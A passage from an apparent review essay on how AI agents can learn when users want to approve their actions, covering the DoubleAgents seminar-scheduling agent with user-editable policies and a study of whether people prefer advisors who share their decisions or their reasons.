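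One student wanted a preview because seeing the draft might make them want to add something or leave something out, not because they were worried about errors. In such cases, approval helps users find out what they want, much like reacting to a sample itinerary, and no instruction given beforehand could fully replace it.

Neither study shows whether people keep these wishes over time, which only a study that follows the same people for months could do. The survey respondents judged imaginary services, and 88% of them called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI, so they don't represent the public. The students spent 45 minutes with one agent, did the tasks in a fixed order and knew that the email went to a test account. Twelve of them had used other tools that act for people, but none had used this one. By their fiftieth email they might be clicking "approve" without reading,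 as the paid testers did with commands, or they might still be checking, because an email to a professor feels more personal than a command to list some files.

If a user hasn't said whether they want to approve actions, an agent shouldn't assume it has permission. During setup, it can show the user a finished email and ask, "Should I send messages like this, or show you first?" A user answering that question is in a situation closer to the students' than to that of someone filling in a general survey.

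### Rules that grow with use

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent around this sort of rehearsal in *DoubleAgents*. It helps people organize a seminar series by emailing speakers, chasing those who don't reply and assigning dates. It follows policies written in ordinary language, such as giving up on a speaker after three unanswered emails. The user can edit the policies at any time and approves each plan and email.

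When the policies don't cover a situation, the agent stops and asks the user, then turns the answer into a new policy for later speakers. This would happen, for example, if a speaker asked to give the talk over Zoom and no policy mentioned remote talks. In a test on 100 messages, a model that had the existing policies and some examples correctly judged whether a message needed the user's attention 93% of the time, compared with 79% for a model with neither. Choosing which existing policies applied was harder. The best version scored 0.70 on a measure where 1 means it missed no policies and chose no irrelevant ones.

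A new policy can easily be broader than the user intended. In one of the paper's illustrations, the organizer wants a speaker to come in person because the audience may be large. Long and colleagues describe a process that turns an answer like this into a policy that remote talks are not preferred. If the policy omits the reason, the agent will also discourage a remote talk by a speaker who expects an audience of eight. The agent could avoid this by asking whether the preference applies only to this speaker or to everyone.

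Ten people used the system for about an hour on each of two consecutive days, with language models playing the speakers. The researchers gave them six starting policies, which the participants refined as problems came up. Participants' self-reported reliance on the agent rose from 4.90 out of 7 after the first day to 5.75 at the end. Their comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 before the sessions to about 6.8 afterward. Comfort with letting it send emails they hadn't seen remained lower, rising from about 3 to 4.3.

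The exception was emails asking a speaker for clarification, which participants became no more willing to let the agent send without review. One participant explained that such emails usually fall outside any plan or policy. People were therefore most reluctant to give up review where written rules helped least, which seems sensible.

Participants' greater comfort doesn't show that the policies worked. The household energy study found that people can finish this sort of process confident in an agent that still predicts them badly. Long and colleagues didn't test whether an agent acting alone on someone's refined policies would treat a new speaker as that person would have. They also had no comparison group, so participants may have relaxed because the screen was familiar by the second day. Long and colleagues invented the speakers too, which makes it more likely that the policies fit the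 problems.

Two organizers later used the system for real events, inviting 27 speakers over three deployments of 4 to 12 days. They had rehearsed for at least two hours with simulated versions of their actual candidates. Both found it useful, but real replies still surprised them, and they kept adjusting the policies and the tone of the emails. The deployments show that written policies can reduce the work of reviewing, but not that users can stop reviewing, since the organizers approved every action.

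### The right decision for the wrong reason

A traveler with a bad knee asks for nonstop flights because changing planes hurts, but the agent assumes the aim is to save time. As long as the nonstop flight is also the fastest, the agent books the right one and the misunderstanding stays hidden. When a one-stop route is faster, the agent wrongly books it.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested whether people care about such differences. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them three AI advisors' answers to eight everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a friend's birthday party clashes with preparing for a presentation. For a person who puts caring for others above achievement, the advisors would say:

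| Advisor | Advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shares decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows you care |
| Shares only the decision | Go to the party | It is good for your reputation |
| Shares only the reasons | Stay home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself |

Participants were asked which advisor they would want to consult on a similar dilemma. They chose the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that agreed with them on everything 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. People may like advice that challenges their conclusion but respects what they care about.

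Participants then considered new tasks, such as replying to an apology, dividing a donation among charities and screening job candidates. They rejected all three advisors in 12% of cases when the advisor would only give advice, and in 38% when it would act for them on the same tasks. When they let an advisor act, they chose each of the three about a third of the time, so sharing a participant's reasons gave an advisor no visible advantage there.

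That doesn't mean people are indifferent to an agent's reasons. Only 93 participants let any advisor act, and the results are compatible with a preference of around 11 or 12 percentage points in either direction. Participants also chose without seeing how the advisors would handle the new tasks, so they may have forgotten which advisor reasoned in which way. Their choices had no consequences. Park and colleagues also inferred each person's favored decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it, so some people may have disagreed with the decision attributed to them.

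The study shows fairly clearly that agreeing with people isn't enough to get their permission to act for them. Participants often preferred to act for themselves even when offered an advisor that matched both their values and the decision those values favored. People who do delegate may not think to check the agent's reasons, so the agent should volunteer them. If it writes "I chose the nonstop because you want to save time" in a booking confirmation, a traveler who wants nonstops because of a bad knee can correct it before a faster one-stop route appears.
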